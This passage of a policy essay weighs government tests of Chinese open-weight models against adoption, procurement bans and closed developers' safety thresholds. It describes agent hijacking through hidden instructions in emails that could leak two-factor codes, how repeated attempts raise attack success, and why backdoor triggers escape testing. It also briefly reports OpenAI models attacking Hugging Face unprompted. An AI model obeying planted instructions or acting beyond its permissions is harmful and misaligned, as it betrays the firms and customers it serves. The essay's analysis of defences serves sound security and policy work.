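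The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Public problems can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it better at new work. An unpublished benchmark avoids most of this problem. These results don't show that Z.ai was dishonest, because PortBench covers one kind of programming and CAISI got the same results as Z.ai on two other benchmarks, in science and mathematics. Still, the PortBench result would have been useful to a firm that wanted the model for programming, and Z.ai had no commercial reason to publish one like it.

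### Which results matter to an adopter

Testing is most clearly useful to adopters in the case of agent hijacking, because the adopter is the victim. The attacker reads the adopter's files or sends messages in the adopter's name. The adopter can also reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model or limiting what the agent can do.

Weak refusals mainly harm people other than the adopter. If GLM-5.2 helps a criminal write an exploit, the victim is the owner of the target computer. An accounting firm that uses the model to summarise invoices loses nothing, because it never asks for an exploit. Some honest adopters may prefer a model that refuses less. A security company testing its clients' systems needs help with exploits, and a cautious model may refuse a biology laboratory's ordinary questions.

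A firm that lets the public use its model has more reason to care, because its customers may ask for something dangerous. It can add a classifier or choose a model that refuses more. These steps protect the firm's reputation more than they protect the public, since criminals can run their own copies.

The most dramatic result in the DeepSeek report is the 94% against 8% under jailbreaking, but most firms have more reason to worry about hijacking. Although both involve persuading a model to do something it shouldn't, the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a hijacking the attacker is a third party and the user is the target.

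Coding scores and prices matter to almost every adopter, but developers and private testers publish these more readily than other results. Governments therefore add more when they test security, or when they check a developer's claims with problems the developer has not seen.

### Choosing an email agent

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and reply. Anyone can email the firm, so an attacker can easily send the agent hidden instructions. The inbox also receives the two-factor codes for the firm's other accounts.

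The DeepSeek results give the firm a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters. If each hostile email has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At R1's rate of 37%, an attacker who sends five hostile emails has about a 90% chance of getting a code at least once. At the American models' rate of 4%, the chance is about 18%, but it rises to about 56% if the attacker sends 20 emails.

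This calculation exaggerates how much repeated attempts help an attacker, because real attempts are not fully independent. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that in early tests by CAISI's predecessor, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Just two independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to about 82%. Even so, the firm can't rely on the model alone.

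The firm should therefore begin with the agent's permissions. If the firm sends two-factor codes to a mailbox the agent can't open, the agent can't give them away. If the agent can only draft replies and an employee has to send them, a hijacked agent can't send phishing emails by itself. The employee still has to read the drafts properly, which gets harder when there are hundreds a day. The firm could instead let the agent answer the original sender automatically but require approval for any other address. It should also stop the agent from installing or running programs, and let it look up only the order of the customer who wrote.

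With these limits in place, the firm can compare models. The July 2026 results favour a closed American model if resistance to hijacking is the main concern. If the firm's emails must stay on its own servers, GLM-5.2 is a reasonable choice and R1 is a poor one. CAISI's figures don't measure the risk in this firm's inbox, since the firm's software and instructions will differ from CAISI's. Before launch, the firm could send the agent harmless hidden instructions, such as a request to add a particular word to its reply, and see whether the agent obeys.

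In this example, the test results help the firm choose a model and understand why permissions matter, while a general warning about Chinese AI would do neither.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it rented. It did not test the service that Z.ai sells, and it warns that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

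The developer's service may add safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that screen documents for hidden instructions. It may give the model standing instructions that customers can't see. The developer can also change the model without telling anyone. A customer of the service might therefore get a more secure model than the one CAISI tested, or one with heavier political censorship. The customer also has to send its data to the developer, which a test of the weights doesn't cover.

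CAISI tried to match the hosted model in one respect by using a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Z.ai appeared to use the same version for its customers. CAISI's scores on two benchmarks also matched the ones Z.ai had published, which helped CAISI rule out mistakes in its setup.

CAISI's hijacking and refusal tests used the American models as ordinary customers get them, with system-level safeguards switched on, but GLM-5.2 had only the protections in its weights. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between an American service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but a firm considering Z.ai's service instead would need a different test.

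### Political lean

The political results show even more clearly how much a model's behavior depends on the way an adopter uses it. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set, so these figures are not comparable with the DeepSeek results.

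Private testers can do this work too. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a larger study by Vals, published on 12 October. Vals asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages and language variants. It scored the answers from −1 for the least pro-China to +1 for the most. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

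Chinese models do not always defend their government. When Vals asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some models from outside China occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions, though DeepSeek's latest model often did. A test that counted only refusals would therefore miss most of the pro-government lean, which models usually show by agreeing with official positions.

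Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model it was working at a company in the United States generally reduced its pro-China lean, as did running the Chinese models inside software for coding agents. A firm that uses Qwen to write code in English can expect less political content than a Chinese-language news service using the same model.

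Models can still show some political slant in routine work. On certain tasks, Vals found that models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. This might matter a lot to a publisher or government department, because readers could take the wording as the organization's own position.

Some of the study's results changed substantially when Vals required yes-or-no answers, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Deciding what counts as "pro-China" also takes judgement, and another tester could decide differently. For most adopters, the exact score is less useful than knowing what affects it. They can then ask the model a few dozen questions in their own language, with their own instructions, and read the answers.

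Vals tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and other models newer than those in CAISI's published political results. Asking models questions and grading their answers is fairly cheap, so adopters depend less on governments for this kind of test than for tests of agent security.

### Did adopters change their behaviour?

When the DeepSeek report came out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". There is little sign in the figures that this put many people off Chinese models.

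Chinese models were already popular. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford researchers' finding that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, just before CAISI's report, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site were based on a Chinese model.

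Chinese open models had reached 41% of downloads by spring 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Developers had made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen alone by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

*Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) describes a study of 1,845 models that Korean developers adapted from existing ones and published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023.

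Other measures of how far Chinese models have spread give conflicting results. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models had only 6% to 13% of use in February 2026, according to CNBC figures quoted in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. By early December their share of tokens was 73%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, but the same article reports that American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can switch models easily and often look for low prices, while app users may never think about which model they have.

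None of this proves that the warning failed. Without it, use of Chinese models might have grown even faster. Download counts also include people who try a model once and automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. The Korean growth came largely from Qwen, which accounted for 864 of the 1,845 models. CAISI's 2025 report was about DeepSeek, so a developer who took it seriously could have switched to Qwen and added to the Chinese total.

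Low use doesn't prove that a warning worked either. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own. But CAISI published its evaluation after that month, so the evaluation can't have caused the slow start.

Prices and better models explain much of the growth. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited by 龙, estimated in June that about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending. A common method was to send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese ones, and keep expensive models for difficult work. A startup official told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for services with many users.

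In the Korean study's survey of 102 small and medium-sized businesses, 80.2% said they feared data leaks and 31.3% had concerns about performance and quality, according to The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models*. These fears may have little to do with government tests. A firm that hosts its own copy of a model sends the developer no data, but it could still lose data if someone hijacked its agent. A test would help the firm judge that risk.

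Some accounts of the DeepSeek results made them less useful. The Decoder wrote that DeepSeek models were twelve times more vulnerable to jailbreaking, but CAISI's figure was for agent hijacking. CNAS (2026), a June report from a Washington think tank, said that "DeepSeek-based agents" were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. That figure came from R1-0528, a 2025 model, and DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro. A reader choosing a DeepSeek model that summer could easily have applied the old result to a newer model.

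It is hard to find a firm that has publicly said it switched models or added protections because of a CAISI result. CAISI could look for such firms by surveying adopters a few months after each report. It could also check whether downloads of the models it criticised slowed after publication, compared with downloads of similar models it had not tested. Either method would give better evidence of its reports' effect than the overall growth of Chinese AI does.

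### Adopters who don't know what they are running

A test result is also useless to an adopter who doesn't recognise the model. When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it under a new name, its customers may not know where the model came from.

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by the government's Geniac programme. People who inspected its configuration files, which describe a model's structure, found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, another company with Geniac funding, built its model on Qwen.

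Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also based on Qwen. This was less of a secret, since the Stanford researchers had already written about it. But someone using an app that runs on Sea-Lion might still not know that a Chinese model was involved.

Usage figures can also fail to show this dependence. The Korean researchers found no mention of Chinese models in about 1,900 public code repositories belonging to 36 large companies, and no Chinese chatbot was among the country's ten most-used AI apps. Yet Korean developers were building almost half of their new models on Chinese ones. The large companies may avoid Chinese models or use them only in private code.

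Adopters who find out the base model still can't be sure that its test results apply to the model they use. CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1, a later version than the one Rakuten used, and Rakuten's own training may have made its model easier or harder to hijack. Vals found that some versions of Qwen fine-tuned by other developers were less pro-China, but the original lean sometimes remained. Security weaknesses might also persist, though a study of political answers can't show that.

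Some buyers care about a model's origins once they know them. Earlier in 2026, Korea's government-backed programme for home-grown AI dropped Naver Cloud because its model used parts of Qwen. Public testers could help buyers by running the hijacking tests on a few popular derivatives as well as the original model. They could also name the products known to use the original. A Rakuten customer could then find the relevant result without first reading a configuration file.

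## Whether test results guide procurement bans

A government can't stop people from downloading a model, but it can decide what runs on its own computers and what its suppliers use for government work. It only has to show that the model is unsuitable for a government network, not that it endangers the public. It can enforce the rule through contracts, without checking what anyone keeps on a private server.

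Test results could make procurement bans more precise. A ban on all Chinese AI would be simple to write but would also exclude models that are cheap and secure enough for the work. With test results, an agency could bar one model because it follows instructions hidden in emails, publish the figures, and lift the ban when a later version passes. CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek's 2025 models and for GLM-5.2 already differ enough to support separate decisions about them.

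The United States has banned DeepSeek across the federal government. The published reasons for the ban contain little evidence that CAISI's tests strongly influenced it.

### The legal instruments

The quickest way for an agency to ban a model is to send staff a memo. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas and Virginia did the same. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also lists New York and Tennessee among the states with restrictions. These rules mainly control what employees install or open in a browser, so they may not cover a copy of the weights inside a product that a contractor sells.

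Congress also banned DeepSeek and High-Flyer, its parent investment firm, at the Pentagon through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). A separate provision bars the DeepSeek application and its successors from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

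Other bills would go further. In February 2025, House members of both parties proposed a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices, and a Senate version followed within weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would create a federal list of AI from countries such as China and Russia and, with some exceptions, bar agencies from using anything on it. Because the bill sorts models by country of origin, a test result could matter only when an agency asked for an exception.

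For its broadest ban, the government used an existing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It grew out of an earlier order to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains how the act works. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and sends an unpublished recommendation to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each can adopt, change or decline the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to reply to the recommendation, and can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of being told about an order.

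Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026, but his department (DHS) made it public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June, but most other accounts give the July date. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove the ones they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It doesn't restrict private firms or individuals.

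The military and the intelligence agencies have parallel orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that these two orders give no reasons and that the civilian order covers more products.

The civilian order applies even to contractors that have never dealt with DeepSeek. They must make a reasonable search for DeepSeek technology in what they supply or use for the contract, including anything from subcontractors, and report what they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Finding the technology could be hard if a supplier has renamed a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, as Rakuten did in Japan.

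Governments can use this kind of restriction against domestic companies too. In March 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a "supply chain risk". By July, contractors were getting demands to certify that they didn't use Claude, and the wording of those demands differed even between offices of the same agency, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026).

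CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) is the most direct official link between testing and buying. NIST says it will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a GSA platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. This could let an agency compare models before relying on one. But known cases of GSA accepting or rejecting a model because of a CAISI test are hard to find, so the agreement shows only that the government intends to use testing this way.

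### Which risks a test can detect

"Security risk" can mean several different things, and most of them call for some other kind of check than a test of the model.

| Risk | Does it affect a copy on the buyer's own server? | Can a capability or safeguard test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a foreign service | No, if the server can't contact the developer | No. The buyer has to check contracts and network traffic |
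| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Yes | Only if the tester happens to set it off |
| Poor security, such as weak resistance to hijacking | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on a supplier | Partly. The copy keeps working, but updates may stop | No |

The DHS order is mainly about the first risk. DHS says DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to company systems, and that prompts typed by federal employees could end up there. These are good reasons to keep employees off DeepSeek's app, but they don't apply to an agency that runs the downloaded weights on a server with no outside connection. The order appears to cover that agency too.

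DHS makes one claim that would apply to a private copy. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the department's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the order supports this warning with research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and an agency that downloads the weights doesn't install the app. CAISI's hijacking results would have been much better evidence, because they concern how the model itself behaves when someone plants instructions in the data it reads.

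Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to test for. If a tester gives a model 10,000 ordinary tasks and sees no sabotage, they can be fairly confident that the model sabotages fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks of that kind. (With no failures in n random trials, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.) But someone who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that ordinary tasks don't contain. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^24 possible sequences, which is far too many to try. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and a buyer worried about one has to rely on other things, such as trust in the developer or limits on what the model can access.

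Contract terms sometimes deal with a risk better than either a test or a ban. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has required its contractors to protect government data that language models process, ExecutiveGov reports. Contractors can't use the data to train models or inform advertising, or sell it to third parties. These terms restrict American suppliers as well. According to CyberScoop, some of the privacy concerns in the DeepSeek order could equally apply to American models.

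A hacking score is also a strange reason for a procurement ban. It measures what criminals could do with the model, and criminals don't need GSA to get it. If the Treasury removes a model that is good at writing exploits, attackers still have their copies, and the Treasury's security staff lose a tool. Hijacking tests are more useful to government buyers, as they are to other adopters.

### The first bans came before the tests

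CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek, so the early bans can't have relied on it. The stated reasons for those bans were also different.

Around 30 January 2025, the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told staff in a notice not to install DeepSeek. The officer wrote that attackers were "already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software", according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). On 31 January, NASA told staff in a memo not to share agency data with DeepSeek or open it on agency devices and networks. In February, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products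 from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Even the Commerce Department didn't wait for results from CAISI, its own testing centre, before telling its staff in March not to use DeepSeek.

It was reasonable to ban the app before the test results were available. An agency can learn where a company stores its data by reading the privacy policy, and it would have been foolish to let staff keep pasting documents into the app for eight months while CAISI ran its tests.

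The later bans could have used CAISI's results. The hijacking figures had been public for more than two months when Congress acted in December 2025, and CAISI had also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro before the DHS order of July 2026. But Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which goes through the order closely, doesn't mention CAISI. The sources it lists include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and the analysis of the iPhone app.

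CAISI may still have influenced the decision privately. Mullin acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and accompanying evidence, none of which is public. The Commerce Department has a seat on the council, so CAISI's results could easily have been part of that evidence. One of the order's complaints, that DeepSeek models could produce inaccurate or biased content, overlaps with what CAISI had measured. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the tests changed the decision or just added to a case officials had already made.

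### The dispute after Kimi K3

Some officials wanted restrictions on Chinese open-weight models well before Kimi K3 appeared. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against the models, but colleagues who feared they would hurt innovation blocked the effort, according to an Axios story relayed by Global Times. That year, an interagency committee also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

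Four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios reported that the launch had revived the push to ban Chinese AI models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the options included procurement limits, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage firms from using Chinese models without forbidding it. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights.

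In a joint assessment published on 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models at hacking. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

The assessment didn't end the dispute. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, debated the response for weeks with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

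Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Bessent suggested sanctions the same day. A hacking test can't settle that accusation, which is about how Moonshot made its model.

The White House came to prefer bans on particular models over a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Test results would have been a natural basis for choosing which models to ban. Companies were already organising against restrictions, and many signed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The New York Times reported that OpenAI, despite having signed the letter, was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models, as was Anthropic.

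Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open models on 24 July in his first post on X. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that restrictions would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. They told officials that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. The administration then dropped the harsher options for now and turned to making American models more competitive.

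The Decoder attributes the outcome to industry pressure and doesn't describe any official changing position because of the assessment. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mainly about money and market power. Diplomacy probably mattered too, since industry officials expected no tough measures before President Xi's visit in September.

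The assessment may have helped opponents of a ban a little. It undercut any claim that Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models at hacking, which made the security argument for a ban easier to answer. But supporters could also quote its finding that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and the assessment doesn't seem to have decided the matter.

The retreat was also narrower than it looked, because the administration in effect gave up measures that would have hurt private companies and kept one that applied to its own agencies and their contractors. Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on the day of Huang's post, while people were still arguing publicly about whether there would be any ban. Kimi K3 can't have prompted the order. DeepSeek had 30 days to reply to the council's recommendation, so the council must have made it by 24 June, three weeks before Kimi K3 came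 out.

DHS hasn't explained why almost three months passed before the order became public. The delay may have caused problems because agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, nearly four weeks before contractors could read the order and warn an agency that one of its tools depended on DeepSeek.

China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and asked Washington to revoke it, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-November and were expected to discuss AI, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. As of early December, the order named only DeepSeek, so an agency could still run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 unless its own rules forbade it.

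That selection doesn't follow the hacking results, since both of those models did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the simulated company network. It fits the hijacking results better, because GLM-5.2 was the most resistant of the open-weight models CAISI compared. But DHS didn't cite those results, and it would probably have raised the same objections to any Chinese company that stores its users' data in China.

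### Warnings in place of bans

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued that bulletins from government agencies would be enough to deter regulated firms from using Chinese models, without a ban. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said such thinking protects incumbents.

As an example of Ball's mechanism, suppose a security agency warns that a certain model is easy to hijack. A bank's compliance officer knows that examiners may ask about the warning, and that the bank will look careless if it uses the model and something goes wrong. The officer rejects the model, although nothing forbids it. Hospitals and defence contractors would reason in much the same way, while a startup or university could keep using it. The government can also withdraw a warning faster than Congress can repeal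 a law, and it doesn't need to search private servers for downloaded weights.

But this works equally well when the warning is wrong. The compliance officer has little reason to check the evidence, because the officer loses nothing by rejecting a good model, while approving a bad one could be a disaster. The bank then pays more for a closed American model, which benefits its seller. A large bank can afford lawyers and engineers to show that its use is safe, but a small one would probably give up.

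A bulletin also gives the developer fewer protections than a formal ban. Under the 2018 act, a supplier can reply to the recommendation and appeal to a court. A company named in an informal warning may lose the same customers without a hearing, so the objection from Manidis and Sacks applies more strongly to warnings than to bans.

The government has already tried something close to Ball's idea. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A compliance officer who read their advisory would have a reason to avoid all six developers, but would not learn whether GLM-5.2 was safe to use with customers' emails. The American developers whose work had allegedly been copied had the most to gain from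 fewer such models. Distillation may well deserve a response, but the advisory is a good example of what the critics fear when it is used as a warning to adopters.

In Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, Chinese analyst Ma Jihua criticizes the same mechanism, saying the United States is using procurement bans, supply-chain rules and Congressional investigations to raise the cost and political risk of using Chinese models. He expects little effect on worldwide adoption because anyone can still download the models.

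Nobody has shown how much regulated firms react to such warnings. Downloads grew after CAISI's 2025 report, which suggests that warnings don't deter developers in general, but banks and hospitals are a small part of those developers and have more to lose. A survey of their compliance officers would do more to settle this dispute than another year of download counts.

Ball is probably right that a warning can achieve much of what a ban would, which makes the quality of the warning more important. A useful warning would specify the model version, the test and the fix. An example would be a warning that an agent running the model leaked login codes in a third of trials, with advice not to give the agent access to a mailbox that receives them. A firm could follow that advice and keep the model. If firms can comply only by buying from another supplier, the critics have a point.

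### Testing that would serve buyers

To help buyers without favouring sellers, a testing programme would first have to test American models on the same terms. An agency could also run OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own servers and might reasonably want a full report on it, but CAISI has used the model only for comparison. Equal treatment would also make it harder for Beijing to call a ban discriminatory.

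The agency should set the limit before it sees any results, or officials could choose one that their preferred supplier meets. It also needs enough trials to tell whether a model exceeds that limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% hijacking rate and a model fails 7 of 100 independent trials. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so the agency can't say with confidence that the model is over the limit. If it fails 70 of 1,000, the range is roughly 5.5% to 9%, all above the limit, and a ban would be much easier to defend in court.

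Test results should also expire. The DHS order covers a company instead of a specific model version, and the secretary has to review it only once a year. DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash days before the order became public. A ban based on hijacking would need a new test whenever the developer released a model it claimed was more secure, while a ban based on where the company stores data would not.

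The developer and any competitor whose model appears in the comparison should get a chance to find mistakes before publication. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with American developers, several of which sell to the government and would benefit if it excluded a cheap rival. CAISI should therefore publish its methods in enough detail for someone outside that group to repeat the test.

Exceptions to the DeepSeek order would be a good place to start using test results. An agency that wants one has to explain why it needs the product and how it will reduce the risk, and CISA then approves or refuses the request in writing. If the agency plans to run the weights on an isolated server, most of the order's concerns about data no longer apply, and the main question is whether the model can be trusted with the files it will read. CAISI could test the model in that setup, with the agency's permissions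 and instructions, to give CISA a result that bears directly on its decision.

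## How open-weight results bear on closed developers' thresholds

A safeguard on a closed model prevents harm only if the attacker has no equally good alternative. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses to help someone write an exploit, so they download GLM-5.3 and get the same exploit from it. The refusal has only delayed the attacker. The best open-weight model therefore sets a baseline for closed developers, and testing shows them how capable that model is.

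Human skill and ordinary software are part of the baseline too. When GLM-5.2 was causing alarm, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how much of the work an attacker could have done without the model.

### The arithmetic of marginal risk

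Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with the tools people already have

In an invented example, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 3% with the best open-weight model, and 4% with a closed model that has no safeguards. The closed model adds three percentage points over no AI, which measures how much AI has helped attackers in total. It adds only one point over the open model, and that point is the most its developer's safeguards can remove, because the attacker could still use the open model.

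In 1,000 attempts, these rates give 10, 30 and 40 successful attacks. Before the open model came out, perfect safeguards on the closed model would have prevented 30 of the 40. Now they would prevent 10, because attackers would use the open model instead.

This assumes that every attacker can switch. If only half can get the open model working, the average success rate across all attackers without the closed model is 2%, and the safeguards still prevent 20 attacks. So a closed developer needs to know how cheap and easy an open model is to use, as well as what an expert tester can get it to do.

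The baseline can also rise after a model's release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's gains in programming and agent skills solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone else with the GLM-5.2 weights could have tried something similar, though few have Z.ai's staff and computing power. A test of the original weights may therefore underestimate the capabilities attackers will later have.

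All of this applies only to misuse. Developers also need safeguards against a model that does harm on its own initiative, and a rival's open release is no reason to weaken those. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told its models to attack Hugging Face. Better containment would have prevented that attack regardless of how many people had a capable open-weight model.

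### What the companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Under a clause on marginal risk in OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that capability area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It promises to share information to support the claim that its safeguards are stronger.

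OpenAI's shorter public version was blunter. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of its line that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause requires more evidence than that line suggests, but it doesn't specify who must provide the confirmation, so OpenAI could rely entirely on its own tests.

Government tests could supply much of the evidence. CAISI measures both what an open-weight model can do and how often it refuses. But in its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, and it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A company that wanted to know what attackers could do with the model would also need to test such a version.

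Open-weight models affect some of OpenAI's thresholds less than others because the baselines differ. For biology, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the invented example, OpenAI would compare the closed model's 4% with the original 1%, however good open models had become. A new open-weight model can't change this threshold, though it can still affect which safeguards OpenAI applies once a model has crossed it.

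OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has no baseline year. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking, for example by finding and exploiting important flaws automatically. If an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether a later closed model with the same ability would still reach High. OpenAI could settle this by setting a baseline year, as it did for biology.

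Other companies have made similar allowances. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said only that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its threshold by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that merely matches what people can already download would not count.

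OpenAI's clause requires the strongest proof, because the other company must have released or developed the dangerous model. Anthropic's 2024 wording could have applied when a rival was only close to doing so, which is much easier to claim and harder for outsiders to check.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause, and it promised to announce any such use. Since GLM-5.3 came out, the company has become stricter in public. On 5 November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements that slow its releases, including stronger evidence that a model behaves well during training.

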